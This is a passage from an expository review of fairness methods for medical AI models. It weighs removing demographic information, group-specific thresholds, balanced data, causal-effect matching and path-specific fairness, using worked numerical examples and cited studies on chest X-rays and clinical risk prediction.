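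Enforcing invariance made calibration worse. For edema, the ordinary network's average prediction was right for women and 1.3 percentage points too low for men. With marginal invariance, it was 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 too low for men. With conditional invariance, it was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 too low for men. A doctor who used either invariant network to treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk would treat more women who didn't need treatment and miss more men who did.

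Removal did more harm in one of the tables, where the task was to predict whether an American earned over $50,000. Marginal invariance cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates between women and men rose from 0.28 to 0.40. One likely reason is that the groups differed more, since 31% of the men and only 6% of the women in the training data had high incomes. Another is that inputs such as marital status and position in the household are related to both sex and income, so it is hard to remove information about sex without losing information about income.

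Even this result depends on the threshold. At a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance seemed to shrink the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, but only because the model predicted a high income for so few people that there was little room for a gap.

### Hidden severity and levelling down

Conditional invariance relies on the assumption that people with the same diagnosis are interchangeable, which may not be true. For example, men with breast cancer tend to have more advanced disease at diagnosis than women with breast cancer.

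Suppose 60 of 100 ill men and 20 of 100 ill women have a severe form of a disease. Conditional invariance requires the ill men and the ill women to have the same distribution of scores. If the network still ranks the patients within each sex correctly, the 60 highest-scoring men are all severely ill, but the 60 highest-scoring women include 40 with mild disease. A hospital that treated the highest scores first would give those 40 women the same priority as the severely ill men. The error-rate gap would not reveal the problem, because the records list patients only as "ill" or "healthy".

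A model can also achieve equal performance by doing worse on the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a network finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, whose images are blurrier. Training it to perform equally well on both groups adds no information to the blurry images. The network can instead discard information from the sharper images until it finds 80% of cases in both groups, which harms the first group without helping the second.

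Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, found that penalising differences between groups' predictions during training reduced performance within nearly every group, including those for which networks trained without a penalty already performed poorly. They trained the networks on hospital and insurance records to predict outcomes such as death and readmission, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and demographic attribute. They penalised differences either among all patients or among those with the same outcome. Without a penalty, the AUC for predicting readmission to Stanford's hospitals was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for white patients, but forcing the predictions to match was a poor way to close that gap.

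### Why some studies found that removal helps

Other researchers have reported benefits. *Drop the shortcuts* found that training on altered copies of the images, called image augmentation, made networks fairer and race harder to detect. To test for shortcuts, Brown and colleagues varied how strongly networks encoded an attribute, and some of the resulting models were fairer and just as accurate.

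Parikh and colleagues suspect that many such methods helped because they did not remove the information. They tried the popular adversarial approach, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's sex from the first network's features, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The gaps between the sexes sometimes shrank, but a newly trained classifier, or probe, could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of about 0.95, because the first network had learned only to make the original second network fail. With one other method, simple probes did hardly better than chance, but more flexible ones reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.91.

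*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why demographic information is hard to remove. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, the layers can scramble information about sex or race but can't destroy it, so a good enough probe can recover it. In about 225,000 training runs with eight methods, the methods that used neither randomness nor rounding had serious trouble removing the attribute. The theorem doesn't apply to the many networks with a function that turns every negative number into zero, because that function destroys information.

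If incomplete removal helped, the strongest argument is for weakening an attribute's trace rather than erasing it. Parikh and colleagues think ordinary networks encode sex and race more strongly than accurate prediction requires, and recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate and fair. Their results at the milder setting support this, but a developer couldn't have identified that setting with a probe. For edema, probes recovered sex about equally well at the milder setting (AUC 0.63) and the strongest (0.62), although the gap in error rates was 0.02 at the milder setting and 0.05 at the strongest. A developer would have to choose the setting by measuring error rates and calibration directly.

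Removal has a stronger justification when the link between the attribute and the diagnosis will disappear in use. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that otherwise it can't be both effective and harmless:

1. Removal has an effect only if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute. If training keeps only useful information, this happens only when the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data.
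2. Removal is harmless only if the attribute doesn't help to predict the diagnosis where doctors use the model.
3. If the two sets of patients are alike, the attribute helps in both or in neither, so one of these conditions must fail.

Real networks don't satisfy the assumption in the first step, since even a network with random weights encodes the patient's race when given a chest X-ray. But the second step, which is the one that matters to patients, doesn't need that assumption.

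Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. When the test patients resembled the training patients, removing demographic information left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups, for all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Next they altered one group's training data by leaving out cases, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested the networks on unaltered data. Removal helped that group only when they had corrupted its images and the attribute was easy to detect in them. When the attribute was hard to detect, removal made predictions worse for both groups, perhaps because the network had to discard features that also showed disease.

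These results support removing demographic information when one group's images have a known flaw, such as one caused by a faulty scanner at a clinic that mainly serves that group, but not as a routine precaution. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended their X-ray study to skin and eye images and found that models corrected to be fair on one dataset were not consistently fair on new ones.

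Conditional invariance should be more robust than marginal invariance to changes in how common a disease is, provided the disease looks the same in each patient. If it becomes more common among women, ill women still match ill men, so the error rates stay equal. The overall distributions no longer match, because more of the women are now ill. When Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in prevalence after training, the gap in flagging rates under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the gap in error rates under conditional invariance stayed at 0.05 or below.

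### Group-specific thresholds

Developers can also change the threshold without changing the network. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine public networks with 13 findings. Within each of the two American hospitals that recorded race, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups. But the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

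A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients', but they found only 50% of real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients. This happens when one group's scores are lower overall, because a shared threshold is then stricter for that group, even if the model ranks its patients equally well.

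The AUCs may still differ somewhat. In Boston the median gap was 0.060, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046, but the test could typically detect only gaps above 0.082. Chance may also explain much of the 0.07 racial gap in AUC that Kim and colleagues found in Boston X-rays.

A lower threshold for the group with lower scores could equalise the error rates without discarding any information. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but didn't test any new ones. Whether a separate threshold is right depends on why the scores are lower.

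Suppose treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 20% or more, and a model estimates a risk of 15% for Hispanic patients whose true risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 15% for Hispanic patients would correct the mistake, as would recalibrating the model. But if their true risk is 15%, the lower threshold would mean treating Hispanic patients at 15% while leaving white patients at 18% untreated. Error rates might be more equal, but patients with the same risk would no longer get the same care.

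The separate troponin thresholds for women and men are an example of the first case, because the same level means something different in each sex. Separate thresholds by race are harder to defend, because a hospital would have to record every patient's race and openly treat patients differently because of it, and race gets closer scrutiny under the American rule on decision tools.

A threshold based on another variable can sometimes serve the same purpose. William Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view (whether the beam enters from the front or the back). Applying these thresholds doesn't require knowing the patient's race.

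Rare diseases have too few cases to set a reliable threshold for each group. In one collection of X-rays that *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined, the test images included only 3 to 19 cases of each rare finding, and many groups had five or fewer. A threshold based on five patients mostly reflects chance. Lowering a threshold also sends more images to radiologists, which helps only if they have time to review them.

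### Balanced data

Training on equal numbers of patients from each group is another common suggestion. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some networks on the same number of X-rays from each racial category. The median racial gap in false positive rates was 0.096 for these networks, compared with 0.089 for networks pretrained on the hospital's usual mix of patients and 0.093 for a network with random weights. However, the final layer still learned from the usual mix, so the experiment doesn't show what balancing every stage would do.

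Training on equal numbers of people from each group also doesn't remove the link between an attribute and a disease, because two groups of 1,000 can still have disease rates of 10% and 2%. Balancing the disease rates does remove it, and Brown and colleagues no longer detected an age shortcut after they did something similar with age. But if the true rates differ, a model trained on balanced rates will underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other. Correcting this would require recalibrating the model for each group, which means using the attribute again.

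## Can a model's reliance be matched to the causal effect?

Ordinary training lets a model rely on sex or race as far as this improves its predictions in the training data, while removal aims to prevent any reliance on them. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) proposes instead that a model should rely on an attribute exactly as much as the attribute affects the outcome. For example, if being female raises the risk of a disease by 1 percentage point, changing a patient's sex should change the predicted risk by 1 point, and if race has no effect, changing it should leave the prediction the same.

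### The penalty, term by term

The method has two stages. The first estimates the attribute's average causal effect on the label, TE:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

Here do(A = 1) means giving everyone the attribute, as opposed to looking only at the people who already have it. The second stage trains a model f to minimise

task loss + R × average of [f(x with A = 1) − f(x with A = 0) − TE]².

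- The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions.
- The difference between the two values of f is the model's reliance, which is how far its prediction moves when the same patient's attribute changes.
- TE is the target for that reliance. With several attributes, the penalty adds one squared term for each.
- R sets the strength of the penalty. At R = 0, this is ordinary training.

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier version of the idea, in which an expert rather than an algorithm supplies the causal effect. The expert chooses a curve, and the method matches the slope of the model's response to the slope of that curve. The curve can be flat, meaning no effect, or have another shape, such as the J-shaped link between body mass index and mortality.

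One test of the penalty used American survey data on people's use of health care. The penalty cut the model's typical direct reliance on race from 0.02 to 0.002, while accuracy fell only from 86.27% to 86.04%. Accuracy fell so little partly because the model had relied so little on race before the penalty. The model also predicted use of care rather than need for it, so its other inputs could still reproduce any shortfall in one group's care, as they did in the software that used costs to measure need.

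### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts a disease from group membership alone. The hospital's records cover two equally large groups, and 10% of the first and 6% of the second have the disease. Group membership itself causes 1 percentage point of this gap. The other 3 points arise because doctors refer members of the first group only when they are quite ill, so a larger share of those who reach the hospital have the disease.

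An ordinary model predicts 10% and 6%, so its reliance is 4 points and the squared term is (0.04 − 0.01)² = 0.0009. If the task loss is squared error, the penalty shrinks the gap between the predictions to (4R + 4) / (4R + 1) points. The gap is 4 points at R = 0, 1.6 at R = 1 and about 1.07 at R = 10. With a very strong penalty, the matched model predicts 8.5% and 7.5%.

Now two other clinics adopt the models, and each first shifts the predictions so that their average is right for its own patients.

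| | Clinic without the referral pattern (average 6.5%) | Clinic with the referral pattern (average 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 7% and 6% | 10% and 6% |
| Matched model | 7% and 6% | 8.5% and 7.5% |
| Ordinary model | 8.5% and 4.5% | 10% and 6% |
| Model that ignores the group | 6.5% and 6.5% | 8% and 8% |

The matched model is exactly right where the referral pattern is absent. Where the pattern persists, its predictions are 1.5 percentage points too high for one group and 1.5 too low for the other. The ordinary model is exactly right where the pattern persists and has errors of the same size where it is absent. These errors can change treatment decisions. With a threshold of 8%, the ordinary model would recommend treating the first group at the clinic without the pattern, although their risk is 7%. With a threshold of 7%, the matched model would recommend treating the second group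 at the other clinic, although their risk is 6%.

At a clinic where part of the referral pattern persists, each model's error is half the difference between its gap and the true gap. The matched model is therefore better when the true gap is below 2.5 points, that is, when less than half of the referral effect remains. A developer has to know both the causal effect and the referral habits of the clinic that will use the model.

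Matching also doesn't correct the overall level of risk. If the clinic without the referral pattern hadn't shifted the predictions, the matched model would have overestimated risk by 1.5 points for both groups.

### Estimating the effect

The hospital's records show a gap of 4 points, but they don't show that 1 of those points is causal. Kumar and colleagues prove that a developer can recover the causal effect in two situations.

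In one, the label depends only on the input that the model sees, as when someone reads a text and marks it as positive or negative. The developer produces versions of the input with the attribute changed and applies the usual label rates to them:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σₓ P(Y | x) × P(x | do(A)).

In the other, the developer has recorded every attribute that affects the label. The effect of one attribute is then the average difference in the label between cases that differ on that attribute but are alike on all the others.

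Neither situation fits a typical medical scan. The disease produces the image, whereas the proofs hold only if the label depends on the input or on recorded attributes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee when the label comes before the input. When radiologists label X-rays from the images alone, the label does depend on the input, but the formula would then give the effect of race on what radiologists write, including any tendency to miss disease in one group, not on the disease itself.

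The second approach fails when a cause is unrecorded. In the worked example, if nobody had recorded how the hospital's patients were referred, the estimated effect would be 4 points. The ordinary model's reliance is already 4 points, so the penalty would not change it.

Kumar and colleagues' own experiments show how large such errors can be. They used artificial sentences, pictures of handwritten digits, and tweets labelled as positive or negative. Each dataset had an attribute that should have no effect on the label, so an accurate estimate of its effect would be zero. The researchers varied how strongly this attribute was correlated with the label or with a cause of the label.

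| Data | Attribute | Estimate with no correlation | Estimate with a nearly perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, all causes recorded | A planted feature | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Artificial sentences, one cause hidden | A planted feature | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Tweets | Author's race | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Despite these errors, the trained models relied less on the irrelevant attribute than ordinary models did, with similar or better accuracy. On the tweets, another method was more accurate, but its predictions changed more with the author's race than an ordinary model's did. None of the data were clinical. Race plausibly has no effect on whether a tweet is positive, but its effect on a disease is rarely so easy to guess.

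Kumar and colleagues explain the method's robustness with a theorem. They summarise it as showing that only the ranking of the estimated effects needs to be right, but it covers a simpler penalty than the method uses. The theorem assumes a linear classifier whose features are already separated by attribute, and its penalty divides the size of each attribute's weight by the size of that attribute's estimated effect. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for a true cause and 0.3 for a stand-in whose true effect is zero. The penalties are then 2 and 3.3 per unit of weight, and a strong enough penalty makes the classifier drop the stand-in. With more attributes, the causes' estimates may also have to exceed the other attributes' estimates by some factor.

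The matching penalty would use the same mistaken estimate of 0.3 as its target, so a model that met the target perfectly would have a reliance of 0.3 on the stand-in. The theorem therefore doesn't show that matching works when the estimates are wrong but ranked correctly.

### What else changes with the attribute?

In the kidney equation, whether reliance on sex looks justified can depend on which other inputs change with it. Suppose that sex has no effect on kidney function, so the target is zero. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL has an estimated filtration rate of 67. Changing only his recorded sex lowers the estimate to 50, and all 17 points would count as unjustified under the penalty.

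But a typical woman with the same kidney function has less muscle and a creatinine of about 1.02, for which the equation also gives 67. If both sex and creatinine change, the estimate stays the same, so the equation meets the target of zero. A developer who enforced that target while holding creatinine fixed would remove the correction that makes the equation accurate for women.

The first comparison measures the direct effect of sex on the estimate and the second measures the total effect. Kancheti and colleagues give a formula that connects the two. If an attribute A changes an intermediate factor M, then for small changes

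total effect on the prediction = direct effect of A + (effect of M on the prediction × effect of A on M).

Calculating the total effect requires a causal graph that shows which inputs are intermediate factors, and an estimate of how much A changes each one. Kancheti and colleagues had no such graph for their real datasets, so they matched only the direct effect.

The right amount of direct reliance also changes when a developer adds an input. In the earlier asthma example, race changed the average risk by 1 point, entirely because one group was more exposed to pollution. A model without pollution data matches this total effect if its prediction changes by 1 point when race changes. Once the model has each patient's exposure, changing race alone should not change the prediction. If a developer kept the 1-point target for the race input, the model would count pollution twice and predict a gap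 of 2 points. Kumar and colleagues' target is a total effect, so the altered patient should differ in everything that the attribute affects. Changing only one field on a form, or a few racial cues in a text, tests only how the model responds to that field or those cues.

### One average for every patient

The penalty compares every patient's change in prediction with the same average effect. The average of the squared differences equals

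(average reliance − TE)² + variance of reliance between patients.

The matching penalty therefore applies whenever a model's reliance varies between patients, even if the average is exactly right. In the earlier breast cancer example, the risks were 1% for women and 0.01% for men, so the average effect of sex was about 1 percentage point. After a suspicious finding, the correct risks were about 34% and 0.5%. The penalty would push this 33-point difference towards 1 point and make a correct model worse. Matching only the average reliance would avoid this, as would estimating a separate effect for each kind of patient, but separate estimates need much more data.

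### A causal effect can still be unfair

Matching a model to a causal effect doesn't make its predictions fair. Race may have a total effect on disease through housing, income and medical care. A model matched to the total effect keeps the resulting difference between racial groups in its predictions, while one matched to the direct effect may drop it, and we can't determine mathematically which effect a model should match.

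The problem is worse when the label is a decision, such as admission to hospital. If race affects whom doctors admit, it has a causal effect on the label, and a model whose reliance on race perfectly matched that effect would reproduce it in full.

### Patients nobody can observe

Even if we accept that race can be a cause, nobody can observe the same patient with another race or sex. Estimating either the causal effect or the model's reliance requires information about this unobserved patient. When the model's input is a form, a developer can at least edit the fields. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the racial cues.

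Researchers have begun to use image generators for medical images. In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) edit a real chest X-ray to resemble one from a patient of another group, while trying to keep the anatomy and the disease the same. The generator learns what each group looks like from hospital records. If one group in those records was scanned on older machines or had more advanced disease, the edit may also change the image quality or the severity. The edited image can't be checked against a real one, because no X-ray exists of the same patient as a member of the other group.

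### Clinical methods since 2023

Several newer clinical methods also fall between unrestricted use and removal, but none of those described here sets a model's reliance equal to an estimated causal effect.

*FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) removes information about sex, age and race from a chest X-ray's features, then adds the three attributes back as explicit inputs. Averaged over four findings, the AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training. The largest gap in error rates between subgroups fell from 0.168 to 0.129, although accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.736. On X-rays from another hospital, the method narrowed the error gap for both findings tested, and the AUC hardly changed.

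The design makes the model's use of these attributes easier to inspect, because it passes through inputs that a developer can change. But ordinary training still determines how much the attributes affect the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues had deliberately widened the differences in disease rates between groups in the training data to about 10 to 16 percentage points, and the network could not distinguish the real part of those differences from the part they had added.

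*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) comes closer to using causes. An algorithm infers from the data which inputs could cause the outcome, and training penalises the influence of the others. An input's influence is its value multiplied by the slope of the prediction with respect to that input. Developers can weaken the penalty when they are unsure whether a causal mechanism exists. The method separates causes from non-causes but doesn't specify how much each cause should count.

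The other methods adjust a model's reliance based on performance. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) weakens age shortcuts without forcing the model to ignore age. In two radiology datasets, it narrowed the differences in error rates across ages with little loss of AUC. This supports partly reducing reliance on age, but the reliance that remains may not match the effect of age on disease.

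*Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026) tests one clinical variable at a time. The researchers train one model normally and another so that the variable is hard to recover from its features, then compare how well the two grade prostate cancer. They interpret a drop in performance as a sign that the variable carries useful information about the disease, but say they don't estimate a causal effect. Removing a shortcut could also lower performance if the test patients resemble the training patients, because a shortcut improves predictions wherever its correlation holds.

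*CIV-DG* (2026) addresses differences between hospitals rather than between patients. Demographics affect both a patient's disease and which hospital the patient attends, so the method keeps them as an input. It trains the model so that, among patients with the same demographics, errors don't depend on the hospital. This should reduce reliance on scanners and staining, but the model can still use demographics in any way that predicts the label.

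### Which routes may count?

Some researchers start from fairness instead and ask which effects of an attribute a prediction may reflect. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a patient's prediction to be the same as it would have been if the patient had belonged to another group. This hypothetical includes everything that would have differed as a result, such as the patient's income or care.

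Counterfactual fairness sets a target of zero for the total effect, which is very restrictive in diagnosis. Sex affects breast cancer, and breast cancer causes lumps, so a lump is partly an effect of sex. A counterfactually fair model could not use the lump without adjusting for sex's effect on it. In the worked example, the only counterfactually fair model is one that ignores the group. Its predictions are off by 0.5 points in each direction at the clinic without the referral pattern and by 2 points at the other.

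Path-specific fairness, which Silvia Chiappa developed in a 2019 paper, blocks only the causal paths that someone has judged unfair. A model that predicts heart attacks could let sex affect its predictions through normal troponin levels, but not through women's lower chance of having an angiogram.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, shows how to measure the routes separately, using 249,958 patients from 181 Australian intensive care units. Of these, 10,436 were Indigenous. He divides the variables into background facts z (age, sex and how deprived the patient's postcode is) and illness on admission w (such as the diagnosis and its severity). Average survival is then

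Σ P(survival | a, z, w) × P(w | a′, z) × P(z | a″),

where a, a′ and a″ each stand for Indigenous or non-Indigenous. Normally all three are the same. Changing only a gives the direct effect, changing only a′ gives the effect through illness, and changing only a″ gives the part due to background differences.

Indigenous patients' survival fell further behind during the first three weeks after admission, but by six months the two groups had almost the same survival because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Being sicker on admission lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points by day 50, and the loss kept growing, in a population where fewer than 10% died. Their younger age raised their survival, as did the direct route. An audit that compared only overall survival at six months would have missed these effects.

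The result depends on how Plečko drew the graph. He treats postcode deprivation as a background fact that being Indigenous does not cause. If discrimination affects where Indigenous people can live, deprivation belongs on an indirect route instead, and the same records would give different effects. Plečko also notes that remoteness could affect who is Indigenous in the data, how ill patients are on arrival and what happens after they leave. The direct effect is especially hard to interpret because it includes every route that the researchers didn't measure.

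Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism applies to the whole approach, because they argue that one can't remove routes such as poverty and keep the racial category unchanged. A defender can reply that a hospital may still learn something useful from a single route, such as the effect of arriving sicker, without settling what race is. This reply is good when the aim is to find something to improve, but weaker when the aim is to say what a patient's risk would be in a society without racism.

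Blocking routes in a model that guides treatment can also deny patients useful care. Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease is 10%, and 3 points of it come from an unjust lack of earlier care. A model that blocked this route would predict a risk of 7%, which is below a statin threshold of 7.5%, so a patient already harmed by the lack of care would also miss out on a useful drug.

Separating the routes makes more sense when the aim is to judge an institution, as in the ratings of dialysis centres.

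### Every correction assumes a causal graph

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that any method of correcting bias assumes a causal structure, whether or not its developers say so. They describe three ways group membership can come to predict a label, and give a pair of medical examples for each. In each pair, they consider it fair for a model to use the link between group and label in one example and unfair in the other.

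| How the groups differ | Fair to use | Unfair to use | Possible remedy for the unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes which patients of each race appear in the data | Collect more data, rebalance it, or remove group information |
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in women and men because of breast density | Some places send patients for ultrasound later in the disease | Collect better data |
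| How people assign the label | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a scan | Software reads X-ray reports less accurately in one language | Label the data again by one consistent standard |

The two cases in each pair can produce identical patterns in the records but need opposite treatment. Ordinary training suits the fair cases, and removing age from an Alzheimer's model would only make it worse. For the unfair ultrasound case, Jones and colleagues doubt that any general correction exists other than better data. They also knew of no image-analysis method that handles fair and unfair routes in the same dataset, although real datasets may well contain both.

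As a rough guide, they suggest imagining an unbiased clinic and asking whether the route would still exist there. They also suggest asking whether there is a known biological mechanism, and whether an ethicist would accept the use of the information. These questions can have different answers. For example, the effect of poverty on disease has no simple biological explanation and may be unjust, but it will almost certainly persist at the clinic that uses the model. The worked example covers only what will persist, which is enough to determine accuracy but not fairness.

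In that example, each way of training the model makes a different assumption about the causal graph at the next clinic. Ordinary training is right if all 4 points of the gap persist, matching is right if only the causal point does, and ignoring the group is right if the gap disappears. Even a perfect estimate of the causal effect wouldn't show which assumption is correct.

Experiments support the view that the source of a bias matters. Jones and Glocker used 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute, and in each they relabelled a random quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy. Accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group when the images revealed the group clearly, but did not fall significantly when they revealed it only weakly (AUC below 0.9).

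They explain this by writing a prediction as an average over groups:

P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(Y | x, a) × P(a | x).

If the image reveals the group, the network can learn a separate, faulty rule for the mislabelled group. Otherwise, both groups share a rule learned mostly from correct labels. Relying on the group was harmful here because the labels were wrong. In the colorectal cancer study, where family histories were incomplete but cancer records were reliable, similar reliance improved the predictions.

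Jia and colleagues try to cover more of the graph, including four routes from a sensitive attribute to an image: normal anatomy, the appearance of the disease, who enters the dataset, and the combined effect of group and disease on who enters. They train diagnostic models on real X-rays mixed with synthetic ones intended to weaken each route. On X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images, the largest AUC gap between racial groups was 43.7% smaller than with synthetic images based on the disease alone, and the average AUC was 0.001 higher.

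This is a good result within the graph that they assumed. But all four routes end at the image and none allows for a wrong label, so the method does not protect against the mislabelling that Jones and Glocker tested. Jia and colleagues also treat both real differences in disease prevalence and uneven sampling as something to counteract. If a real difference persists at the clinic, removing it by balancing can harm calibration, and comparing AUCs within groups would not reveal that error.

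Better data can sometimes settle the question that the algorithms can't. Jones and colleagues call the active collection of unbiased data one of the simplest and most effective remedies. In the worked example, researchers could test a random sample of each group, including people no doctor had referred. With 2,000 people from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to distinguish a gap of 1 point from one of 4. To begin to distinguish a 1-point gap from none, researchers would need to narrow the interval to 1 point either side, which would take nearly 5,000 people from each group.
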